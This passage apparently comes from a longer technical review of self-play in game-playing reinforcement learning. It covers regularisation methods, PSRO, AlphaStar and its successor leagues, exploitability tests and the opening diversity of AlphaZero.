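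When an agent plays against a copy of itself, its early habits can reinforce themselves. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) shows this in the stag hunt, which is not a zero-sum game. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare. In one version, each gets 4 points if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter loses 100. Hunting the stag has the higher expected score only if the other hunter does so more than 99% of the time.

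In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt the stag or for both to hunt hares, but training that starts from random probabilities rarely reaches the better equilibrium, the stag. Tang and colleagues proved that the chance is at most about 2%. If the lone stag hunter loses only 5 points, the limit rises to 27%. To address this, they train agents on many versions of the game with randomly changed rewards, then test the resulting strategies in the original game. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, reaching the same equilibrium every time would narrow an agent's style but not weaken the agent.

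An agent also learns nothing directly about situations it never enters. Suppose a winning plan takes ten unusual moves, and the agent tries each of them 1% of the time, independently of the others. The whole plan then appears once in 10^20 games. Playing that many games at the pace of AlphaGo Zero's training would take about 170 billion years. This assumes the plan gives no advantage until it is complete. If the first two moves improved the agent's chances, training would make them common and could then add the rest step by step. Search may also find a sequence the policy itself would almost never produce.

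One way to reach such situations is to start some training games in the middle. If a game begins after nine of the plan's ten moves, the agent only has to make the last one, which it tries once in 100 games. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) takes such starting points from recorded games. The recorded players must be competent at the controls, but they don't need a good strategy.

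The method was tested on small card games in which the agent had to walk across a grid to select each action, so useful sequences were hard to find by chance. With the same amount of computation, training that included mid-game starts reached lower exploitability. In a hidden-information game, however, changing the starting points can change what a player should infer about the opponent's cards, so the agent may learn the equilibrium of a slightly different game. Telling the agent which games started in the middle reduces this problem.

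### Pulling the latest policy towards equilibrium

Researchers can often stop the cycling by rewarding unpredictability as well as winning. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions. It is 0 if the policy always chooses the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of the policy's entropy to the reward. More generally, regularisation penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy. If the reference gives every action the same probability, the penalty has the same effect as an entropy bonus.

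Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria…*, call their version magnetic mirror descent and the reference policy a magnet. At each step, the new policy is the *π* that maximises

Σ *π*(*a*) *q*ₜ(*a*) − *α* KL(*π*, *ρ*) − (1/*η*) KL(*π*, *π*ₜ)

Here *q*ₜ(*a*) is the average score of action *a* against the opponent's current policy, *ρ* is the magnet and *π*ₜ is the agent's current policy. KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and it is 0 when they are the same. The first term favours actions that score well. The second pulls the policy towards the magnet, more strongly if *α* is large, and the third keeps the step small unless *η* is large. The solution is

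*π*ₜ₊₁(*a*) ∝ [*π*ₜ(*a*) × *ρ*(*a*)^(*αη*) × e^(*η* *q*ₜ(*a*))]^(1/(1 + *αη*))

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose an agent starts from the earlier 50/30/20 mixture of rock, paper and scissors and plays a copy of itself. Rock then scores −0.1, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.2. With *η* = 1 and no magnet, one update changes the policy to 44% rock, 40% paper and 16% scissors. Paper becomes more common, as it should, but scissors, which beats paper, becomes rarer. With an even magnet and *α* = 0.5, the result is 41%, 38% and 21%. Without the magnet, repeated updates move the policy around the equilibrium. The magnet adds an inward pull at every step, so the policy can converge to a point.

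In rock-paper-scissors, that point is the exact equilibrium, because the equilibrium is also an even mixture. In most games, the magnet shifts the result to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. The next table shows the result of using an even magnet in the three-plan war game.

| Strength of the magnet (*α*) | Rush | Greed | Defence | Exploitability |
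|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 30% | 39% | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 21% | 37% | 42% | 0.02 |
| Approaching 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0 |

A weaker magnet makes the final policy harder to exploit, but training takes longer to reach it. In this game, Sokota and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the distance to the final policy, measured by KL, halves at every step when *α* is 1. When *α* is 0.1, the theorem holds only for much smaller steps, and halving the distance can take about 70 of them. The theorem gives no such guarantee without a magnet.

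Perolat and colleagues put the penalty into the reward instead. An agent loses points for choosing an action more often than the reference does, and its opponent gains the same number, so the game remains zero-sum. The latest policy then converges to the equilibrium of the altered game. To reach an equilibrium of the original game, they use the altered game's equilibrium as the reference for another round of training, and repeat. The penalty shrinks as the policy and its reference become more similar. They prove that the sequence reaches an equilibrium of the original game, provided that all the original game's equilibria give every action a nonzero probability. Regularised Nash Dynamics, the method behind the Stratego program DeepNash, also replaces its reference periodically.

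*NashPG* (Yu, Liu and Clément L., 2025) proves that, in two-player zero-sum games with several moves, its procedure gets closer to an equilibrium with every repetition. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (Zhang and Stella, 2026) adapts a model from evolutionary game theory whose latest policy converges without regularisation.

A moving reference that is out of date can cause training to collapse into an exploitable policy. In *GARIP*'s neural-network experiments, this happened in 10 of 40 runs when the reference was replaced every 200 updates, but in none of 40 when the reference was a running average of past policies with the same average lag. This is probably because a reference replaced at intervals reaches twice its average age just before each replacement. Replacing it more often removed the difference. In the same paper's larger table games, too strong a pull towards the running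 average made the policy match its average while exploitability stayed at around 0.1, so a policy that has stopped changing may still have a substantial weakness.

### What the guarantees cover

The strongest guarantees apply when an agent stores separate probabilities for every situation in a table and learns from exact average scores. Sokota and colleagues' proof requires a complete plan for the whole game, or an equivalent table of sequences of moves. When they applied the same update separately in each situation, as reinforcement learning normally does, it converged in their small test games, but they had no proof that it always would. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) reports that later work has extended the guarantees for regularised training to policies updated in this way.

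The guarantees also depend on how researchers handle the magnet. Sokota and colleagues got close to exact equilibria in small games by gradually weakening the magnet or letting it trail behind the policy. But *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that neither change to magnetic mirror descent has a known convergence result, and that some exploitability always remains with a fixed magnet.

Game size is another limit. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that regularised policy gradients come within any chosen distance of an equilibrium in a time that grows as a power of the number of states. That is a strong result for a small card game, but Go has so many states that even a time proportional to their number would be far too long to be practical.

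Neural networks use the same weights for many situations instead of storing each state separately. A correction in one situation can therefore change the policy in another, and the network learns from sampled games instead of exact averages. The proofs for tabular methods don't cover the resulting errors. An entropy bonus doesn't ensure that the agent visits every important situation either. It makes individual moves more varied, but a plan that requires ten particular moves can remain extremely rare. Even if the agent tried each move 10% of the time instead of 1%, it would complete the plan about once in ten billion games.

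Regularisation can still work well in settings the proofs don't cover. Sokota and colleagues tested magnetic mirror descent with neural networks on two small board games with hidden moves. It became harder to exploit with more training, while a standard policy-gradient method did not reliably do so. *EMAgnet* (2026) describes later tests in which strongly regularised versions of the policy-gradient method matched or beat older approaches in five large hidden-information games.

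## Controlled comparisons of self-play and more varied training

To test whether self-play makes an agent narrow or exploitable, researchers train similar agents against different opponents and compare the results. The answer depends on what they measure, because the training method that produces the highest average strength may not produce the agent that does best against its most difficult opponent. Computation also matters, because training a set of varied opponents takes more of it than training copies of a single agent.

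### Best responses to a growing set of policies

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a general method for training against many policies. In a two-player game it works as follows:

1. Each player starts with one policy, which chooses its actions at random.
2. The policies play each other, and the program records the average scores in a table.
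3. From this table, the program calculates a mixture of policies for each player, which gives a probability to every policy the player has so far.
4. For each player, reinforcement learning trains a new policy against the other player's mixture. Before each training game, the program draws one opponent from the mixture and keeps it fixed until the game ends.
5. The new policies join the set, further games fill in the missing scores, and the program returns to step 3.

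Several older methods differ only in how they choose the mixture. If all the weight goes to the newest policy, each agent trains only against its predecessor. Equal weights give fictitious play. Using an equilibrium of the table as the mixture gives double oracle, which always reaches an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game, although it may first have to add every strategy in the game.

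In the three-plan war game, suppose both players start with rush. The best response is defence, so training adds defence to the table. Defence beats rush, so the equilibrium of this two-plan table is to defend every time, and the best response to that is greed. Once training adds greed, the equilibrium is the safe 20/40/40 mixture. No plan can beat this mixture, so training stops.

An equilibrium mixture may leave some policies out, and an agent that never faces them may not learn to beat them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy a minimum probability of being the opponent. They also built a faster version that trains a fixed number of agents, called levels, in parallel. Each agent plays against a mixture of the agents at its own level and below.

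### Dependence on a training partner

The same researchers measured how much ordinary training makes agents depend on the opponents they learned with. Two agents learned side by side, each treating the other as part of its environment. The researchers repeated the training several times with different random seeds, then paired agents from different runs. If the agents had learned the game in general, they should have done as well with agents from other runs as with their training partners.

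In laser tag, two players move around a small map, see only part of it, and score a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. On the smallest map, training partners scored 30.4 points between them, while players that hadn't trained together scored 20.0, or 34% less. On the largest map, the drop was 72%. The drop was only 0.3% in a game about collecting apples and 2% in one where both players had to reach a destination. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because players in those games hardly need to respond to each other.

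In laser tag, training with ten parallel levels cut the loss for the whole mixture of agents to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15% on the largest. The top-level agent alone lost 15% and 12%, respectively, so varied training also produced a single agent that depended much less on its partner.

In this version of the game, a tagged player loses no points, and the figures add both players' scores together. A lower total means players that had not trained together tagged each other less often, not that one of them found a way to beat the other. The experiment is therefore evidence of overfitting, but it does not measure exploitability.

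Lanctot and colleagues could measure exploitability in Leduc poker, a game with six cards. The neural version of fictitious self-play ended up harder to exploit than either form of PSRO, although PSRO improved faster at first and won more from weaker fixed opponents. The researchers suggest that fictitious self-play learned a more accurate average for each situation, whereas PSRO mixes by picking a whole policy before the game starts. Facing varied opponents may therefore make an agent better at exploiting others without making it the hardest to exploit.

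### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar applied a related idea to StarCraft II on a much larger scale. Its agents first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, instead of starting from random play. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first builds air units, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. This is the problem of local equilibria, where a change helps only after thousands of correct steps.

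DeepMind therefore kept using human games during self-play. Agents lost reward for moving too far from the imitation policy. In some games, the main agents also earned a reward for following a strategy from a human game, described by its first 20 buildings and units and by what the player built overall. A simplified test measured the effect on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts is rated 0 and the game's built-in "Elite" bot is rated 603. The complete method reached 1540, imitation alone reached 936, and self-play without any human data reached only 149.

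After imitation, the agents trained in a league, a growing collection of frozen copies of themselves that served as opponents. Twelve agents trained at the same time, four for each of the game's three races (sides with different units and buildings). Over 44 days, they added almost 900 players to the league.

| Type of agent | Number | Main opponents | After adding a copy to the league |
|---|---|---|---|
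| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents and past players | Continues training |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents | Starts again from imitation |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | Starts again with a probability of 25% |

The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to deploy. Main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for a strategy that no player in the league could beat. Exploiters didn't have to be good all-round players. An exploiter joined the league once it had won more than 70% of its games against its targets, or after a time limit. The main agents played 35% of their games in self-play, 50% against past players from the whole league, and 15% against past main exploiters and against earlier main agents they could no longer beat.

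Choosing past players with equal probability would waste many games on opponents that the agent already beats. AlphaStar's prioritised fictitious self-play instead chooses opponent *B* for agent *A* with probability

*f*(*w*(*B*)) / Σ *f*(*w*(*C*))

where *w*(*B*) is *A*'s win rate against *B* and the sum covers every available opponent *C*. The standard weight is *f*(*w*) = (1 − *w*)^*p*, and a higher power *p* concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. Exploiters and struggling main agents can use *w*(1 − *w*) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength. With three past players and *p* = 2, the shares are:

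| Agent's win rate against the player | Equal choice | Weight (1 − *w*)² | Weight *w*(1 − *w*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

This matters most for rare counter-strategies. Suppose the league has 100 players, and the agent wins 90% of its games against 99 of them but only 20% against one exploiter. If every opponent is equally likely to be chosen, the agent plays the exploiter in 1% of its games, so it could ignore the exploiter and still have a high average win rate. With the squared weight, it plays the exploiter in 39% of its games.

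### What the league added

DeepMind tested parts of this method on one map, with one race and a limited number of training steps. It started with only main agents, then added main exploiters, and finally league exploiters. It measured the Elo of the main agents and the relative population performance of the whole league, which is the expected result against another league when each is treated as one player choosing among its agents in the best proportions.

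| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Both measures rose at each step, but the test somewhat favoured the larger leagues. The opponents used to calculate the Elo ratings included 20 early league exploiters from AlphaStar's full training, so agents that had trained with league exploiters had practised against similar opponents. Training each exploiter also adds to the total computation.

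Another test compared ways of choosing opponents in a league that contained only main agents. Besides Elo, the researchers recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent only | 1519 | 46% |
| Past versions, chosen equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1273 | 70% |
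| Half current agent, half hardest past versions | 1540 | 71% |

Plain self-play earned an Elo rating almost as high as the best method's and far higher than that of training only against past versions. But its lowest win rate against any earlier version averaged only 46%, a weakness that Elo alone doesn't show. The agent kept getting stronger overall while forgetting how to beat some of its predecessors, as theory predicts for a game with cycles.

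In the full league, DeepMind counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters made up most of the league, but not enough of it to explain such a large difference. Main agents mostly beat their own earlier versions, so cycles rarely formed among main agents alone. The main agents also improved against 17 strategies that the researchers had kept out of training, such as an early attack with cannons.

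### Leagues that narrowed

A league does not guarantee variety. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt AlphaStar's league at Tencent with far less computing power. Its agents played only one race, Zerg, on one map. The league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. Other units gradually disappeared, and within five days nearly all of the league's members were building the same few: Zerglings, Roaches, Banelings, Queens and Ravagers. An earlier run of more than 20 days had produced much the same result.

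Exploiters that restart from an imitation-trained model need a lot of training to catch up with a main agent that never restarts. Han and colleagues couldn't provide that much training, and their exploiters fell behind. The team estimates that AlphaStar's league processed training data about 50 times as fast, although AlphaStar also had to learn three races and four maps.

The Tencent researchers then trained six versions of the imitation agent, each on human games featuring a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an attack with workers. New exploiters started from these versions, while others continued from an earlier exploiter that was still competitive with the main agent. With the same amount of computation, the new league kept using a much wider range of units. Much of this variety came from people, who had chosen the six strategies.

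Training against exploiters can also create new habits. At one stage, a strong exploiter in Tencent's league would wall off its base and then attack with Mutalisks, which fly. The main agent learned to build air defences whenever it saw a wall, even if it had seen no sign of flying units. An opponent who built a wall and then attacked on the ground could presumably have taken advantage of the resources wasted on air defence.

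In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues report that late in training, the exploiters in their rebuilt version of AlphaStar could no longer beat the main agent. DeepMind had also seen its main exploiters grow weaker, and took this as a sign that the main agents had become robust. Huang and colleagues thought the exploiters had instead become too weak to find the main agent's remaining flaws.

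Their alternative, ROA-Star, gives each exploiter a particular direction to explore. Some start from the latest main agent and refine a human strategy that it already wins with often. Others start from imitation and follow a human strategy that the main agent hasn't learned to carry out properly. All agents also learn to predict what the opponent is building and are rewarded for scouting that improves the prediction.

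The researchers trained ROA-Star and their version of AlphaStar for ten days each with the same computing resources, then tested both main agents against every player in the two leagues:

| | AlphaStar version | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70% | 84% |
| Lowest win rate against any player | 1% | 44% |

The AlphaStar version therefore had at least one severe weakness that training against its own exploiters had not fixed. This supports Huang and colleagues' reading over DeepMind's, at least for the smaller league. Huang and colleagues add that human opponents easily beat the original AlphaStar with some uncommon strategies. ROA-Star's 44% is less conclusive, because nobody trained a new adversary against the finished agent in this test, and one might have found a better counter.

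ROA-Star changed both the exploiters and the agents' ability to predict their opponents. In shorter tests of the separate parts, directed exploiters improved the main agent's worst result more than exploiters that followed randomly chosen human strategies. Prediction and scouting by themselves raised the win rate against one specialised strategy from 22% to 52%, and against three others by 6 to 10 percentage points.

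### Larger populations and new adversaries

A more direct test is to freeze the finished agent and train an adversary against it. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, did this in two small games and measured how long the adversary had to train before it could beat its victim. They trained the victims either by self-play or against a population of *n* opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Each opponent was trained as much as the victim, so the population method used *n* + 1 times as many training steps in total.

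One game was a zero-sum version of laser tag, in which being tagged costs a point. Victims trained for 25 million steps. Adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to come out ahead of self-play victims, though some victims were much harder to beat than others. Training victims against a larger population of opponents generally made the attack slower. With 80 opponents, the adversary needed almost twice as long as against self-play victims, but smaller populations gave most of this benefit.

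Training a victim with 80 opponents took 81 times as many steps but less than doubled the adversary's work. Czempin and Gleave did not compare this training with self-play that used the same total computation, although they argue that more self-play usually does little once an agent has stopped improving.

When the adversaries' training continued to 50 million steps, they also beat the population-trained agents on average. Adversaries attacking self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps, so the self-play agents looked more robust by the end. That probably reflects unstable adversary training, since those adversaries had already found ways to win. It is similarly uncertain whether Go programs trained against adversaries to fix their weaknesses can withstand a new attacker.

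In the other game, Simple Push, an aggressor tries to keep a defender away from a target. Only the defender knows which of two landmarks is the target, so the aggressor has to watch the defender's movements. At first, adversaries could not outperform self-play agents. They succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave gave the players a channel for sending 50 different signals, which had no effect on the game. An ideal player would ignore the signals, but they could confuse an imperfect one.

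Here, a population of two opponents gave about as much protection as a population of 16. Against a new adversary with the same amount of training, the population-trained aggressors did about as well as the self-play agents had done against their own training partners. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the population size needed depends more on how many broad strategies a game has than on how many positions. That agrees with Czarnecki and colleagues' proof, in which a population has to be large enough to cover a layer of strategies that beat one another in cycles.

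### Results in favour of plain self-play

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the need for varied opponents. It uses five hidden-information games that are small enough to calculate exploitability exactly but much larger than the usual test games. They are a version of liar's dice and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and Hex, played on a 3×3 board where players can't see their opponent's moves. Each game has between about 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart.

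The researchers compared seven training methods. Three, including magnetic mirror descent and the widely used PPO, were policy-gradient methods in which a single network played both sides. The other four were the neural version of fictitious self-play, PSRO, Regularised Nash Dynamics, and a method based on regret (how much better other actions would have done in hindsight).

Poorly chosen settings can make any method look bad, so Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings for each method in each game, with three random seeds per setting. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps. None of the four specialised methods outperformed the policy-gradient methods, either in exploitability or in direct matches. PSRO and the regret method mostly did much worse.

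Plain self-play did so well largely because of a strong entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for randomizing its choices. On average, the best weights for this bonus were between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular software libraries use values between 0 and 0.01. Self-play may therefore have done poorly in earlier comparisons because it ran with settings designed for single-player tasks. In these games, keeping the agent from becoming too predictable worked better than training it against a variety of opponents.

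The resulting agents still had weaknesses. Rudolph and colleagues estimated the exploitability of their version of magnetic mirror descent at about 0.14 in one tic-tac-toe game and 0.20 in one Hex game. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, an opponent averaging 0.20 wins 60% of games and loses 40%. All the methods still seemed to be improving when training stopped.

Four of the five games are quite similar. One of the five, the version of hidden Hex where a player who tries an occupied cell may choose again, has an unusual solution in which the first player can always win without randomizing. PSRO found an equilibrium in that game in some runs, although it did poorly in three of the others. The researchers tested only the original versions of PSRO and fictitious self-play, not the dozens of later variants.

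These results are consistent with the need for human games and exploiters in StarCraft II. On a 3×3 board, random variation soon produces every kind of opening, so the main danger is probably that training will cycle. A more random policy reduces that danger. In StarCraft II, slightly more random actions would hardly ever produce a well-organised air attack, so an agent would have little chance to learn how to answer one.

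A study of Big 2, a card game in which four players race to get rid of their cards, also supports plain self-play. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained PPO agents on a laptop for 320,000 games each. One agent always played against its current self, one against earlier copies of itself, and one against a fixed rule-based player called Smart. Patwa tested each agent against three copies of the same opponent, so an agent as strong as that opponent would win 25% of the time.

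| Training opponents | Win rate against simple "Greedy" rules | Win rate against Smart |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Earlier copies | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 55.4% | 37.8% |

The agent trained by current self-play came first in both tests. It even beat Smart more often than the agent trained only against Smart did. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent limits the range of situations in the game, and that games against old copies often repeat mistakes the agent has already corrected. Variety might become more useful with much longer training.

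The gap between training against the current copy and training against earlier copies is small. Each figure comes from one trained agent and 1,000 test games, so luck in the test games alone could account for a difference of 3 percentage points. Patwa found the same ranking with a different learning method, which makes the result somewhat more convincing. The ranking also agrees with AlphaStar's test, where current self-play had a much higher Elo than training against past versions. But Patwa didn't measure exploitability or results against past versions, and AlphaStar's plain self-play did badly on the latter.

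In Big 2, self-play can also narrow an agent's choices. Without an entropy bonus, the agent often gave more than 90% of the probability to a single action, even at the start of a game, when several plays might be reasonable. A moderate bonus raised its win rate against Smart from 37.1% to 43.5%, but doubling the bonus lowered it to 39.7%.

### Varied populations and varied agents

A league can contain many strategies even if its main agent uses only a few. Developers may deploy the whole population and choose a different member for each game or position, as with the diverse team of AlphaZero chess programs. If they deploy only one agent, the rest of the league affects its play only through its training.

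Han and colleagues examined the games that AlphaStar's Zerg agent played against people. Whenever the opponent also played Zerg, the agent fought with Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers, supported by Queens. Against the other races it added a few more units. Han and colleagues suggest that training may have failed to find good alternatives, or that the Zerg-versus-Zerg match-up may not require them.

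An agent can also prefer a narrow strategy and still respond flexibly. Tencent's main agent mostly used the same three fighting units against a copy of itself. When an exploiter attacked with Mutalisks, the main agent built many Hydralisks, which are effective against flying units. Against Lurkers, which attack from underground, it built more Overseers to detect them. Observers who saw only its self-play games would have underestimated its range. The varied league may not be the only cause of this flexibility, because Han and colleagues also wrote rules into the training that encouraged these two responses.

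ROA-Star's tests give cleaner evidence. Agents with and without opponent prediction usually preferred the same two technology buildings in the same order. The agent with prediction was more likely to change even the first building when it faced a different strategy, and it won more often. The useful variety here was changing plans in response to the opponent.

Variety is difficult to measure. Many measures compare the probabilities that two policies give to each action. In *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, Fu, Du and colleagues describe a football game in which one player stands far from the ball and moves randomly. Two policies that differ only in those movements can get a high difference score, although the team attacks in the same way. An agent rewarded for variety by such a measure can therefore earn the reward without learning a new strategy.

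Fu and colleagues also compare three routes across a 5×5 grid, two close to the diagonal and one along the edge. Most people would call the two diagonal routes similar, but one action-based measure gives a difference of 0.5 between them and only 0.125 between a diagonal route and the edge route. A measure based on the distance between the squares visited gives 5.7 and 11.3, which matches human judgement. Unit counts in StarCraft II avoid the problem of meaningless actions, but they can't distinguish two ways of using the same army.

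Researchers can also vary the agents' objectives. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, attribute the limited style of self-play agents to their shared objective of maximising the average result. In their method, each agent has a number *τ* between 0 and 1. Better-than-expected results are weighted in proportion to *τ*, and worse ones in proportion to 1 − *τ*. At *τ* = 0.2, falling short of expectations counts four times as much as exceeding them by the same amount, so the agent learns to play cautiously. At 0.8, it learns to take risks. Jiang and colleagues report distinct kinds of behaviour, with performance as good as or better than other methods.

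A similar narrowing can happen when language models train by self-play, with one model writing questions and another learning to answer them. *R-Diverse* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, attributes the fading gains of such training to questions that look varied but repeatedly require the same reasoning. Its method stores earlier questions, penalises the question-writer for returning to them, and judges variety by the skills a question requires instead of its wording.

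## Evidence from chess

Because optimal play in chess needs no randomness, a narrow style matters only if it leaves a program prone to mistakes in positions that an opponent can reach. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, came to play a narrower range of openings during self-play, with little apparent loss of strength. It also had blind spots in positions unlike those in its training.

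### AlphaZero's openings

Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero learned without human games. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tracks how the network's opening preferences changed over a million training steps. At the start, all 20 first moves were equally likely, which gives an entropy of 4.32 bits. By the end, the entropy in three separate training runs had fallen to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, about the same as for an even choice among seven or eight moves.

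Human openings, by contrast, became more varied over time. In recorded games from before 1800, the entropy of White's first move was only 0.33 bits, because almost everyone began by advancing the king's pawn. By the end of the twentieth century, it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level games, about as varied as an even choice among three or four moves. The first moves of AlphaZero's network were still more varied than those of top players. However, the network learned from training games that included deliberate randomness, so its figures probably overstate the variety of AlphaZero's play in matches.

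A few moves later, a single training run can be much narrower. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White attacks a knight on the third move, Black's two main replies are a pawn move (3...a6) and the Berlin Defence (3...Nf6). Four runs gave them these probabilities:

| Training run | 3...a6 | Berlin Defence |
|---|---|---|
| First | 89% | 6% |
| Second | 2% | 93% |
| Third | 5% | 89% |
| Fourth | 86% | 8% |

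Each AlphaZero run settled on one reply, but not all runs settled on the same one. According to the paper, there is no major theoretical difference between the two replies, so the choice probably did AlphaZero little harm.

DeepMind also tested AlphaZero in openings chosen for it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) examined the 12 most popular human openings, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database. AlphaZero had discovered and frequently played all of them during self-play. It then played a 100-game match from each opening against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, and won every match convincingly. Its preferences were narrower in shogi (Japanese chess), where it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely the other.

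The later paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describes a longer match in which AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero also won from the opening positions of the 2016 computer championship, many of which favoured one side. In another match, Stockfish chose its first moves from a fixed book, and the researchers added a little randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves so that the games would not repeat. AlphaZero still won by a large margin, but the randomness led to some extra losses. A program that varies its moves may have to play some that it rates below its best.

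These matches show that AlphaZero could play well outside its favourite openings. They don't measure its exploitability, because nobody had trained Stockfish to find AlphaZero's weaknesses.

### A team of players in one network

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) asked whether a varied team of AlphaZero players would have fewer blind spots than a single player. They trained ten players within one neural network. The network receives the board and a label for the player whose turn it is, and its move probabilities and forecasts depend on that label. Together, the ten players played as many training games as an ordinary AlphaZero.

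To make the players differ, the researchers kept an average of the positions each one reached, recording where its pieces stood and whether it could still castle. Write *ψ*ᵢ for the average of player *i*, and *ψ*ⱼ for that of the teammate most like it. The diversity reward for a position is

*r* = [1 − (*d*/*ℓ*)³] × *φ* · (*ψ*ᵢ − *ψ*ⱼ)

Here *φ* describes the position, *d* is the distance between the two averages, and *ℓ* is the target distance. The product on the right is large if the position is more typical of player *i* than of its teammate. The bracket controls how much that counts. It is 0.875 at half the target distance, 0 at the target, and −7 at twice the target, where the player earns more by becoming similar again. The players can therefore concentrate on winning once they are different enough.

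Nine of the players learned from a mixture of this reward and the game's result, while player 0 learned only from results. The players developed visibly different habits. For example, one tended to place its bishop on the long diagonal beside its king, and another castled late and occasionally queenside.

The players' choices became more alike when they searched more. Across 3,233 known opening positions, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position with 400 simulations a move, and 1.65 with 100,000. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that stronger play may leave less room for variety, as in the spinning-top model. Another possible reason is that the players had learned to differ under the 400-simulation search used in training.

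### What the team could solve

To solve a puzzle, each player searches the position separately. The program then chooses which player's answer to use, without knowing the correct one. Choosing the player with the highest forecast would reward overconfidence, so the main rule considers all players whose forecasts are within a small margin of the highest and picks the one with the lowest forecast among them.

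The hardest test positions included two drawn positions by the physicist Roger Penrose that look won or lost to a computer. The researchers added variations of these and other fortresses, defensive set-ups that the side with more pieces can't break through. The program had to judge the result of each position in this Penrose set correctly, while most of the other puzzles asked for the best move or sequence of moves. The table gives the percentage solved with 100 million simulations per position.

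| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team, using the rule | At least one player correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge (15 puzzles) | 30 | 42 | 42 | 53 |
| Penrose (53) | 45 | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Hard Talkchess (200) | 66 | 68 | 78 | 84 |
| Lichess (560) | 94 | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Strategic Test Suite (1,088) | 97 | 97 | 97 | 99 |

The team's advantage was largest on Hard Talkchess, a collection of positions that computer-chess enthusiasts had found difficult for engines. On the Penrose set, choosing among the players did not improve on player 0's score. Often one of the players had the right answer, but the rule picked a different player.

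Ten players also need about ten times as much search as one. To check whether the extra search explained the gain, the researchers gave the best player several attempts at the Lichess puzzles with different random seeds. A team of different players still solved more. Several separately trained copies of ordinary AlphaZero also solved more puzzles together than one copy did, so separate self-play runs have partly different weaknesses.

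AlphaZero could learn most of these positions by practising them. The researchers had a version with less training start half its self-play games from the puzzles, without showing it the solutions. It then solved 76% of the Challenge set and 96% of the Penrose set. In another experiment, they trained it on some of the Penrose set and tested it on the rest. This training fixed the practised positions and close variations, but not the general weakness. AlphaZero solved 88% of the unseen positions when they were variations of positions in training, but only 12% when they all came from a Penrose position it had never practised.

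### The 50-point advantage

The team also played matches against ordinary AlphaZero from 74 opening positions, with each program playing both colours. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler had chosen openings that strongly favoured one side, to reduce draws. Both programs used 400 simulations a move, which took about a tenth of a second.

| Player used by the team | Score against AlphaZero | Elo advantage |
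|---|---|---|
| Player 0 in every opening | 54.3% | 30 |
| A player chosen for each opening | 57.2% | 50 |
| Best player for each opening in hindsight | 58.6% | 60 |

The other nine players also beat AlphaZero when used alone, by 21 to 29 points, so learning different styles didn't make any of them weaker than AlphaZero. But the full-sized versions were each trained only once, so luck in training could account for some of the difference.

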